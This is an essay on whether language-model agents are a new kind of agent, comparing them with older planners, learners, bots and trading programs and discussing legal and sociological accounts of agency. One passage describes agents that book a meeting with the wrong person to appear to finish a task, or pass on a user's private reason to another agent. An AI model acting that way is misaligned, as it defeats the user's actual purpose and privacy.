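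General game players are a better counterexample. In competitions that began in 2005, programs received the rules of a game they had never encountered, had a short time to prepare, and then played it. They could switch from a board game to a puzzle without a programmer's help. But the rules, written in a formal language, covered every legal move and every way of winning, and no such rulebook exists for office work.

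Breadth is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind than the first two, because language-model agents handle a vastly wider range of tasks than older software. But breadth is a matter of degree. A program that plays two games is broader than one that plays a single game, and there is no obvious number of domains at which a program becomes a new kind of thing.

### Representing what actions lead to

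Several accounts hold that real agents represent the outcomes of their actions before choosing. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give one of the more demanding versions. Their main subject is whether a system could be an agent without any classical physics, but their definition applies to ordinary machines too. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility,

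$$E_i=\sum_j p_j^i\,U_j^i,$$

where $p_j^i$ is the probability that action $i$ leads to outcome $j$, and $U_j^i$ is how desirable that outcome is.

Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The exercise is worth 5, getting wet is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 80%. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise, so its expected utility is $0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times 5=-3$. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3. People rarely do this arithmetic, and Adlam and colleagues treat it as an idealisation of weighing up alternatives.

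A thermostat fails this test because it never compares alternatives. The trained price setter also fails, because it looks up stored values and has no model of how its rival will respond. But R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, passes, at least in small worlds. As Butlin describes it, R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state, and fills in both from experience. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. AlphaGo also looked ahead in this way to choose moves, although its programmers had given it the rules of go.

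Some older systems may even be ahead on this property. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by a group at IBM, defines "functional agency" by three conditions. The system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes. Each condition comes in degrees. For models of outcomes, the lowest level is association, or knowing what tends to go with what. Next comes intervention, knowing what will happen if one does something, and then the counterfactual level, knowing what would have happened if one had acted differently. The paper rates five examples:

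| System | Bases its actions on | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The current reading | None | None |
| Autonomous car | The estimated state of the car and its surroundings | Intervention | Changes its driving with conditions |
| Robotic gripper | The estimated position of the object | Intervention | Updates its policy after successes and failures |
| Language model | The conversation so far | Association | Changes its responses with context |
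| Human | Flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactual | Can change how it learns |

The language model ranks below the car and the gripper on modelling outcomes, and below the gripper on adaptation. These ratings are for a language model by itself and reflect research on models from 2024 and earlier. With tools, a language model can try something and observe the result, and according to the paper, such interaction can give a whole system abilities that its parts lack.

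Adlam and colleagues cite two theorems that suggest a higher rating for capable agents. Under the first, any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its training. Under the second, a system that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. If so, language-model agents that finish long tasks in unfamiliar settings are doing more than association. But the theorems apply to any sufficiently capable system, so they don't distinguish language-model agents from a capable robot, and they don't show that R-Max lacked a model. *Agency as a functional kind* requires counterfactual models, but this requirement wouldn't separate language-model agents from older software either, since the paper's definition deliberately covers both living and artificial agents.

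### A break that falls in a different place

Butlin defends a difference in kind, but one based on how systems learned. On this view, a system is an agent if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it has learned to do things because of what they make possible later.

Butlin mainly contrasts the Atari player with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned by labelling a picture, receiving the right label and adjusting itself. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of that answer's later effects. The Atari player, by contrast, could learn to make a move that earned no points itself, because the move led to a position where points were available.

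Applied to the older cases, this has some surprising results:

- The price setter is an agent. Butlin holds that a policy remains one after its training ends, because its outputs still occur for reasons that go back to the training. Kenton and colleagues generally deny this.
- YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender is an agent by the same reasoning, but Pinterest's bandit is not, since its training treated each choice as having no effect on the next situation.
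- The Remote Agent is not an agent. It could plan, but people supplied its model of the spacecraft, and Butlin thinks a planner with a ready-made model has too little autonomy.
- A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it receives next.

Butlin was writing in 2022, and developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, where an early action such as opening the right file makes later ones possible. Those models probably meet Butlin's criterion. If so, the criterion groups them with a table of 3,375 numbers that sets prices, and groups the Remote Agent with the thermostat. This is a real difference in kind, but it doesn't separate older software from newer software.

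It also ignores some differences in what systems can do. Butlin says that a network that learns to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour from examples is not an agent, even if it acts the same way. His reason is that a history of learning gives a system goals by which one can judge its actions, much as natural selection gives a heart its function. Two language-model agents could also give identical answers even though one had practised the tasks and the other had only imitated records of success. Butlin may be right about what a goal is, but a company choosing between the two agents would have no use for his account unless their histories also led them to behave differently in new situations.

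### Acting for reasons

The most ambitious proposal for a difference in kind is that language-model agents act for reasons. Suppose an agent plans to delete old files to free up space, and a colleague points out that last night's backup failed. Unlike a PID controller, which cannot respond to objections, the agent can withdraw the plan, explain why, and suggest moving the files instead.

Whether older systems ever acted for reasons depends on how much that requires. Dung discusses a later argument by Butlin that reinforcement learners that use a model, as R-Max does, already act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung objects that this is only goal-directed control, which means choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes. Psychologists test for this in animals by training a rat to press a lever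 for food, then making the food unpleasant away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it next encounters the lever, before it can learn that pressing now brings something bad, it was acting on the value of the food and not just from habit. R-Max would pass a version of this test because it would adjust its choices as soon as someone lowered the relevant value in its reward table, whereas the price setter would carry on as before until it had relearned its own table.

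According to Dung, a system acts for reasons only if its beliefs are separate from its goals, can combine with each other and with different goals, and change with new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. SHRDLU fell short of this standard. When asked why it had moved a block, it could answer that it was clearing the one underneath, and if asked why again, it could go back to the original command. But these answers only reported the order of its subgoals, and SHRDLU could not consider whether a reason was a good one.

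A language-model agent at least produces text in which it considers exactly that. It is hard to show that the text has the right connection to the action, because the agent could have settled on moving the files anyway and then written an explanation that fitted. Testers could check by changing one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the files when the backup has succeeded and keeps them when it has failed, the backup is probably a reason on which it acts. If its choice depends more on which option the user mentioned first, the stated reason does not explain the choice. Even an agent that passed such a test in many situations might not meet Dung's requirement of reflection.

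Of the proposed differences, acting for reasons has the weakest older counterexample, so it has the best chance of setting language-model agents apart by itself, though it hasn't yet been shown to do so. R-Max already acted for reasons in 2002 if the standard is undemanding. Nobody has shown that language-model agents in general meet Dung's more demanding standard, for which Dung's own minimal examples are humans and perhaps intelligent animals.

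### What older agents had and newer ones lack

Researchers on multi-agent systems, who have studied groups of interacting programs since the 1980s, tend to find the claim that language-model agents are new irritating. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for the intelligent agents that Wooldridge, Jennings and others described in the 1990s. One of Botti's examples is IBM's description of an agentic home, where an overall system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, an arrangement researchers had long called a multi-agent system.

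Others argue that the new systems lack features of older designs. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, list ten established concepts and find that current agentic systems have most of them only in a weak form or not at all. The first is the belief–desire–intention design, in which a program stores its beliefs, its goals and which of those goals it has committed to. It keeps a commitment until it achieves the goal, finds it impossible or adopts a more important one. A flight-booking agent can therefore have an explicit rule to stop after trying the sensible routes from Amsterdam to Paris, rather than book one through Rome.

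Dignum and Dignum contrast this with a language-model agent that cannot arrange a meeting with the right person and books one with somebody else who is free. That booking resembles the task but does not serve its purpose. They also worry about messages between agents. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent, trying to be helpful, might ask the visitor and pass on the reason for the question. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", but ordinary English often leaves unclear which is meant.

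Wooldridge also co-wrote *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). The paper accepts that language-model agents respond to their surroundings and can take the initiative, which are two parts of the classic definition. It argues that they lack native social behaviour, because developers mostly train each model alone to answer users and then use instructions to assign roles to several copies. It also argues that many so-called multi-agent systems amount to little more than a vote among copies. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) adds that a model's reliance on prompts makes its autonomy harder to establish.

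These critics describe the systems of 2025 and earlier, and some of the failures they cite may have become rarer since. Their point about explicit structure is less likely to become outdated, because a better model doesn't automatically have stored commitments that a programmer can inspect. But explicit structure doesn't separate new software from old, since worms, recommenders and trading programs have no explicit beliefs or commitments either. Classifying software by whether it has explicit goals would group the Remote Agent with belief–desire–intention programs, and language-model agents with the Slammer worm.

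The lack also does not seem essential to the new systems. Dignum and Dignum themselves suggest starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model handle the practical details of its actions, while the agent checks the results. They also claim that true agency emerges only in relation to others. This is harder to accept, because it would mean that a spacecraft alone in deep space could not be an agent, however well it planned.

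### The combination that no older system had

Each older counterexample depended on work that people had done beforehand:

| Older system | What it could do | What people had to supply first |
|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU | Carry out English commands and work out the steps | Every word, object and action in its world of blocks |
| Remote Agent | Compose its own plans and repairs | A model of each activity and device |
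| Genetic programming | Write programs nobody had thought of | Building blocks and a numerical score for each task |
| General game players | Play unfamiliar games | The complete rules in a formal language |
| R-Max | Learn what its actions do, and look ahead | A finite list of states and actions |

A capable language-model agent can accept a loosely worded task in a field that nobody has formalised for it and compose actions that nobody has listed, which none of these older systems could do. The combination of ordinary language, open-ended action and breadth therefore distinguishes the new systems, although none of the three does so alone. Representing outcomes does not distinguish them further, because several older systems already did it.

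The three features belong together, as those of a real kind should, because they all come largely from one source, a model that has absorbed a vast amount of human writing about almost every subject. Without such a link, a sceptic might say that the combination was chosen to give the desired answer, since a long enough list of features can mark off anything. The surrounding plans, memory, tools and repeated checking do not explain the features. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo note that a classical ranker or handwritten rules could also power an agent in their kind of system. If someone replaced the language model with rules and kept everything else, the agent could again handle only what the rules covered.

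But this explanation also weakens the claim that the new systems have a new kind of agency. A chatbot without tools has much the same breadth and command of language, yet many definitions would not count it as an agent. Language models add general knowledge that a program can use without a person formalising it first. Combining that knowledge with an old kind of loop produces agents with far more discretion. Botti similarly accepts that language models are a "leap in capability" over agents with a fixed library of plans, but insists that the systems built on them are still intelligent agents in the old sense.

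Even the need for preparation is a matter of degree. In 2025, Průcha and colleagues ended up giving their computer-use agent what amounted to a script. A later model may need one sentence of instructions for the same job, and somewhat more for a job with unusual requirements.

### How far current agents get unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing inference code, which runs a model after its training.

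None of the older systems could have attempted these tasks. That is strong evidence of a very large difference, but it doesn't show a difference in kind. The language models of 2019 would also have scored close to zero, and they were early versions of the same technology.

The main measure of such progress is also continuous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating a model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. The evaluation group METR, which developed the measure, has since found it harder to keep up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A scale in minutes can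 show a sudden jump, but no point on it marks where a tool becomes an agent.

OpenAI's percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people are likely to hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the change. However, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that for tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes still needed a person to step in. In these figures, supervision shrinks gradually rather than vanishing when a system crosses into a new category.

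### Small improvements and sudden usefulness

Language-model agents went from curiosities to everyday tools within a few years, which may seem odd if their properties changed gradually. An intermediate view is that a gradual change in what a system can do may cause an abrupt change in what people can use it for, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and an agent needs 100 steps to do it. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, counting any mistake that it repairs as right, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{100}$. The person spends 10 minutes explaining the task and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. The person's average time, in minutes, is

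$$40+180\,(1-p^{100}).$$

| Steps the agent gets right | Tasks it completes | Person's average time | Compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 219 min | 39 min lost |
| 98% | 13% | 196 min | 16 min lost |
| 99% | 37% | 154 min | 26 min saved |
| 99.5% | 61% | 111 min | 69 min saved |
| 99.9% | 90% | 57 min | 123 min saved |

Delegating starts to save time once the agent completes more than 22% of the tasks, which requires getting about 98.5% of the steps right. An improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly be noticeable in any single step, but it would make delegating save time instead of wasting it. With these invented times, OpenAI's March figure of 23% would save the person about one minute per task, and its October figure of 46% would save about 43 minutes.

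The view passes this test, but the switch is sharp only for one person with one sort of task, and the threshold depends on how long checking takes. If checking took an hour instead of half an hour, an agent that completed 23% of the tasks would not be worth using, while one that completed 46% still would be. Across a whole economy, where tasks and ways of checking them vary, adoption would be spread over years. The contrast between monitoring training runs and writing inference code suggests that, within the same company, agents can be well past the threshold for one job and barely at it for another.

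The other qualification is that thresholds of this sort are common in older software. A worm outbreak dies away if each copy infects an average of 0.9 other machines before someone removes it, but can spread across the network if the average is 1.1. A car that needs a person to intervene every ten miles must have a driver, while one that needs this only every ten thousand miles can carry passengers without one. These differences have large effects, but nobody would say that the second worm was a new kind of program or that only the second car was an agent.

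## Is the agency in the system or in how people describe it?

Both the search for a difference in kind and the graded scales assume that a system has agency whether or not anybody notices. Timaite and Castelle argued in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that this is a mistake. They see agency as a status that people grant in particular settings. Nobody can measure how much of it a program contains, so they think talk of "increasing agency" makes no sense. They also suspect that such talk is convenient for companies that want their software blamed when something goes wrong.

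A driving licence is a status of this kind. Two people can drive equally well when only one has a licence, and their driving wouldn't show which. Timaite and Castelle borrow the phrase "social licensing" for the way people come to treat something as an agent. One of their examples is literal, because California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars. These decisions change what the cars are allowed to do without changing their software.

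This goes further than Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, because a status exists only if other people recognise it, while an observer can choose a frame alone.

### What the definitions left out

Timaite and Castelle studied what AI researchers have meant by agency. They started with the most cited papers on AI agents since the mid-1990s, traced the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, and selected a few influential definitions. They compared these definitions with an account from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act.

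Their table covers six definitions from the 1990s, including those of Franklin and Graesser, Russell and Norvig, and Wooldridge and Jennings. All six include control and design. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation or any part of accountability, because he expects an agent to return favours. None includes praise and blame or a right to act.

Six hand-picked definitions can't show what a whole field thought, but the pattern is believable. The pattern is much weaker evidence for Timaite and Castelle's conclusion that the definitions are incoherent. That conclusion holds only if accountability is fundamental to agency, which is the point in dispute. An engineer designing a refinery controller needs to know whether it senses the effects of its actions, but can leave the question of blame to others.

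Other sociologists had already extended agency to objects. In actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour and others developed from the 1980s, anything that makes a difference is an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. By that standard, the Slammer worm was an actor as soon as it disrupted a network. Timaite and Castelle agree that agency isn't located inside an individual, but they object that this theory neglects power and accountability. If everything that makes a difference is an actor, the people who released the worm are only a few actors among many. On Timaite and Castelle's account, Slammer would be an agent only if people treated it as answerable for what it did.

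They think most people don't treat language models this way either; few users, for example, would expect an AI agent to return a gift. But they accept that language models are agents *for* the researchers who test them for deception, because those researchers already treat the models as having duties and as anticipating what others will do.

In a related argument, Mbioh (2025) argues in *Beyond possessive agency* that what people watch on TikTok and YouTube comes from the user and the platform acting together. UK and EU law instead treats agency as something each user possesses and the platform as a separate tool. Mbioh's account is a reasonable description of a feedback loop that runs through a person. Mbioh also claims that the gap between what these systems predict and what users do has become negligible. That is harder to believe, because the systems still have to try out some videos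 to find out who likes them.

### Does the word shift the blame?

Chan and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They hold that recognising agency in software does not make people less responsible, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm. They agree with critics that talk of AI agency can hide human decisions and labour, but they argue that people who rule out agency in software will not notice when they are handing decisions over to it.

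The comparison with employers shows that people who delegate a task can still be responsible for what happens. It doesn't show that they keep all of the responsibility, because an employer who had checked the employee's record carefully would not be liable for negligent hiring. Many legal systems fill this gap with a separate rule that holds employers liable for what their staff do at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Software would need a similar rule, since a program has no money to pay for damage.

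Timaite and Castelle are right that a company might try to escape blame by calling its software an agent, but there is little sign so far that this works in court or with the public. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people tended to hold the developers of fictional AI robots morally responsible, and not the robots. Timaite and Castelle cite research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable.

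Chan and colleagues have the better case on whether agency can increase. A system that selects the papers for a literature review determines more for itself than a search engine does, however people describe it. A thermostat does not gain a second way of heating the house when a family starts blaming it for cold mornings. Timaite and Castelle could reply that only flexibility has increased. That would be a fair point about the word "agency", but they would be conceding that something in the system had increased. Timaite and Castelle's argument is stronger on accountability, because measuring a system's discretion does not establish who should answer for what it does.

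### Were Wikipedia's bots fighting?

Wikipedia's maintenance bots are scripts that make routine edits, such as repairing links, from their own accounts. They are a good test of how much a description can add, because two groups of researchers both counted reverts but described them very differently. In a revert, one editor undoes another's work by restoring an earlier version of a page.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans three times. Bots were also more likely to return a revert. In the English edition, reverts went both ways in 46% of the bot pairs that had any, compared with 9% of the human pairs. The paper describes these exchanges as sterile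 "fights" that sometimes went on for years.

The same paper gives reasons for caution. Bots make far more edits than people do, and on English Wikipedia only about 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, whereas 7.9% of human edits were reverts of other people. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the reverting was between bots that maintained links between language editions. They believed this reverting had ended after 2013, when the central database Wikidata began to supply those links.

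Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, made in seven language editions between 2001 and 2016. Of the 561,936 that affected articles, 93.9% drew no revert in return on the same page. Half came at least 62 days after the original edit, a long delay if the bots were fighting.

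The two findings about retaliation look contradictory because the researchers counted different things. Suppose one bot undoes another's edit on a page about Japan, and the second bot undoes an edit by the first on a page about Peru. Tsvetkova and colleagues would count this as a pair of bots that reverted each other, while Geiger and Halfaker would count two reverts that drew no response.

One supposed fight, which Tsvetkova and colleagues had mentioned in press interviews, was between Xqbot and DarknessBot over a page about relations between Japan and the United States. When an editor renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect to the new one. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in this article's title. An older title now led to a redirect instead of the article, so Xqbot pointed it straight to the new title. Later that year, another editor removed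 the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the older title back to the title without spaces. This restored the redirect page's earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert, although both bots were running the same code to update redirects and the disagreement was between the editors, over punctuation.

To sort the other reverts, Geiger and Halfaker searched for more than 60 patterns in the notes that bots leave with their edits, then checked random samples by hand. Repairing redirects and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts on articles. They put real conflicts at no more than 4%, and probably about 0.5%. Both were long-standing Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation that runs it. This experience helped them interpret the records but may also have made them sympathetic to the bots. They published their data and code, so others can check the classification.

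Some of the conflicts were real. FrescoBot shortened links that repeated the same word, and Mathbot kept restoring the longer form in its lists of mathematicians. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored the deleted parts, and the two bots made 396 reverts across 15 pages.

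Calling the reverts a "fight" implies that each bot was acting against the other, which a count of reverts doesn't show. DarknessBot would still have corrected the redirect, and FrescoBot would still have shortened the link, if a person had made the edits they undid. Even where the bots' tasks did conflict, each responded to the text on the page and had no goal of defeating an opponent. Geiger and Halfaker's preferred word, "collaborative", has a similar fault, because it suggests that the bots shared a purpose when only their developers did.

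The answers about feedback, discretion and adaptation are the same whichever of the two words is used. These bots read pages that their own earlier edits have altered, but they follow fixed rules that they don't revise. They are agents to about the same extent as an unattended office bot.

Geiger and Halfaker think researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit. This makes the combined system look much more adaptable than the bot alone, since CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed it soon after people complained. It also shows some real fights, such as a two-month dispute in which dozens of people wrote 17,500 words about which pages Mathbot should link to.

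### Contracts that no person saw

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even if nobody has settled what an agent is. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the loss came from 13 trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new ether-bitcoin orders, so the supply of orders slowly ran down.

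Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offer came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program also had too few orders to work from. The program therefore used a price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance for that situation. His price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

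Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court may set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

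The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or in a position to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They would also consider anything that he or whoever ran the program learned later, up to when the contract was made. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority accepted this, and the defence failed. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

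This reasoning relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which the court took to mean that it always gives the same output for the same input and does only what a programmer has told it to do. Both were true of B2C2's program, but a program can fit the first description without fitting the second. Once trained, the price setter from Calvano and colleagues' experiments also gives the same output for the same input, yet no programmer chose its prices. What its programmer knew while writing the code would reveal little about why it charged a particular price. The reasoning therefore depends more on whether a person specified the response than on whether the program is predictable.

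One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the case should proceed on the basis that any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Early on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought that this came too late to count as knowledge of a mistake, and that a man who had planned to exploit one was unlikely to have sent it. Mance also thought that a court concerned with fairness could consider whether someone had tried to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. He and the majority broadly agreed about how the programs worked but disagreed about whose knowledge should count, and when.

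### Programs that learn

The ruling does not settle how the law should treat a program that learns its own responses. The majority said legislation might eventually be appropriate for algorithmic trading, but saw no need to fundamentally redesign the law at the time. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case of programs that can respond differently to the same input and run without human involvement.

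In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law went further than the ruling when it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can choose to enact. The model law covers contracts made using artificial intelligence as well as fixed programs. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

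These rules can apply to a learning program because they don't depend on what its programmer intended. The optional article also seems closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, since its test is what people could reasonably have expected of the action itself. But a model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and this one doesn't make the program a party to the contract.

### Which disputes are about the system?

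| Dispute | What it is about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was DarknessBot responding to Xqbot or only to the redirect? | The system | Its code, or a test in which a person sets the redirect |
| Would B2C2's program change its fallback price if trades at that price lost money? | The system | Its code, or a simulation |
| Were the Wikipedia bots fighting or collaborating? | The description | Agreement on what the words require, since the edits are on record |
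| Can agency increase? | The description, once people agree on what the system can do | A choice between defining agency by abilities and by accountability |
| Should B2C2 have kept the bitcoin? | The allocation of a loss | A legal rule about whose knowledge counts |
| May a company run driverless cars in California? | Permission | A decision by the state |

Facts about a system can still affect who should bear a loss. The majority could look to Boonen because he had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself. If the program had learned that price from experience, deciding whether to call it an agent would not have told the judges what anyone had intended, so they would have needed a different rule.
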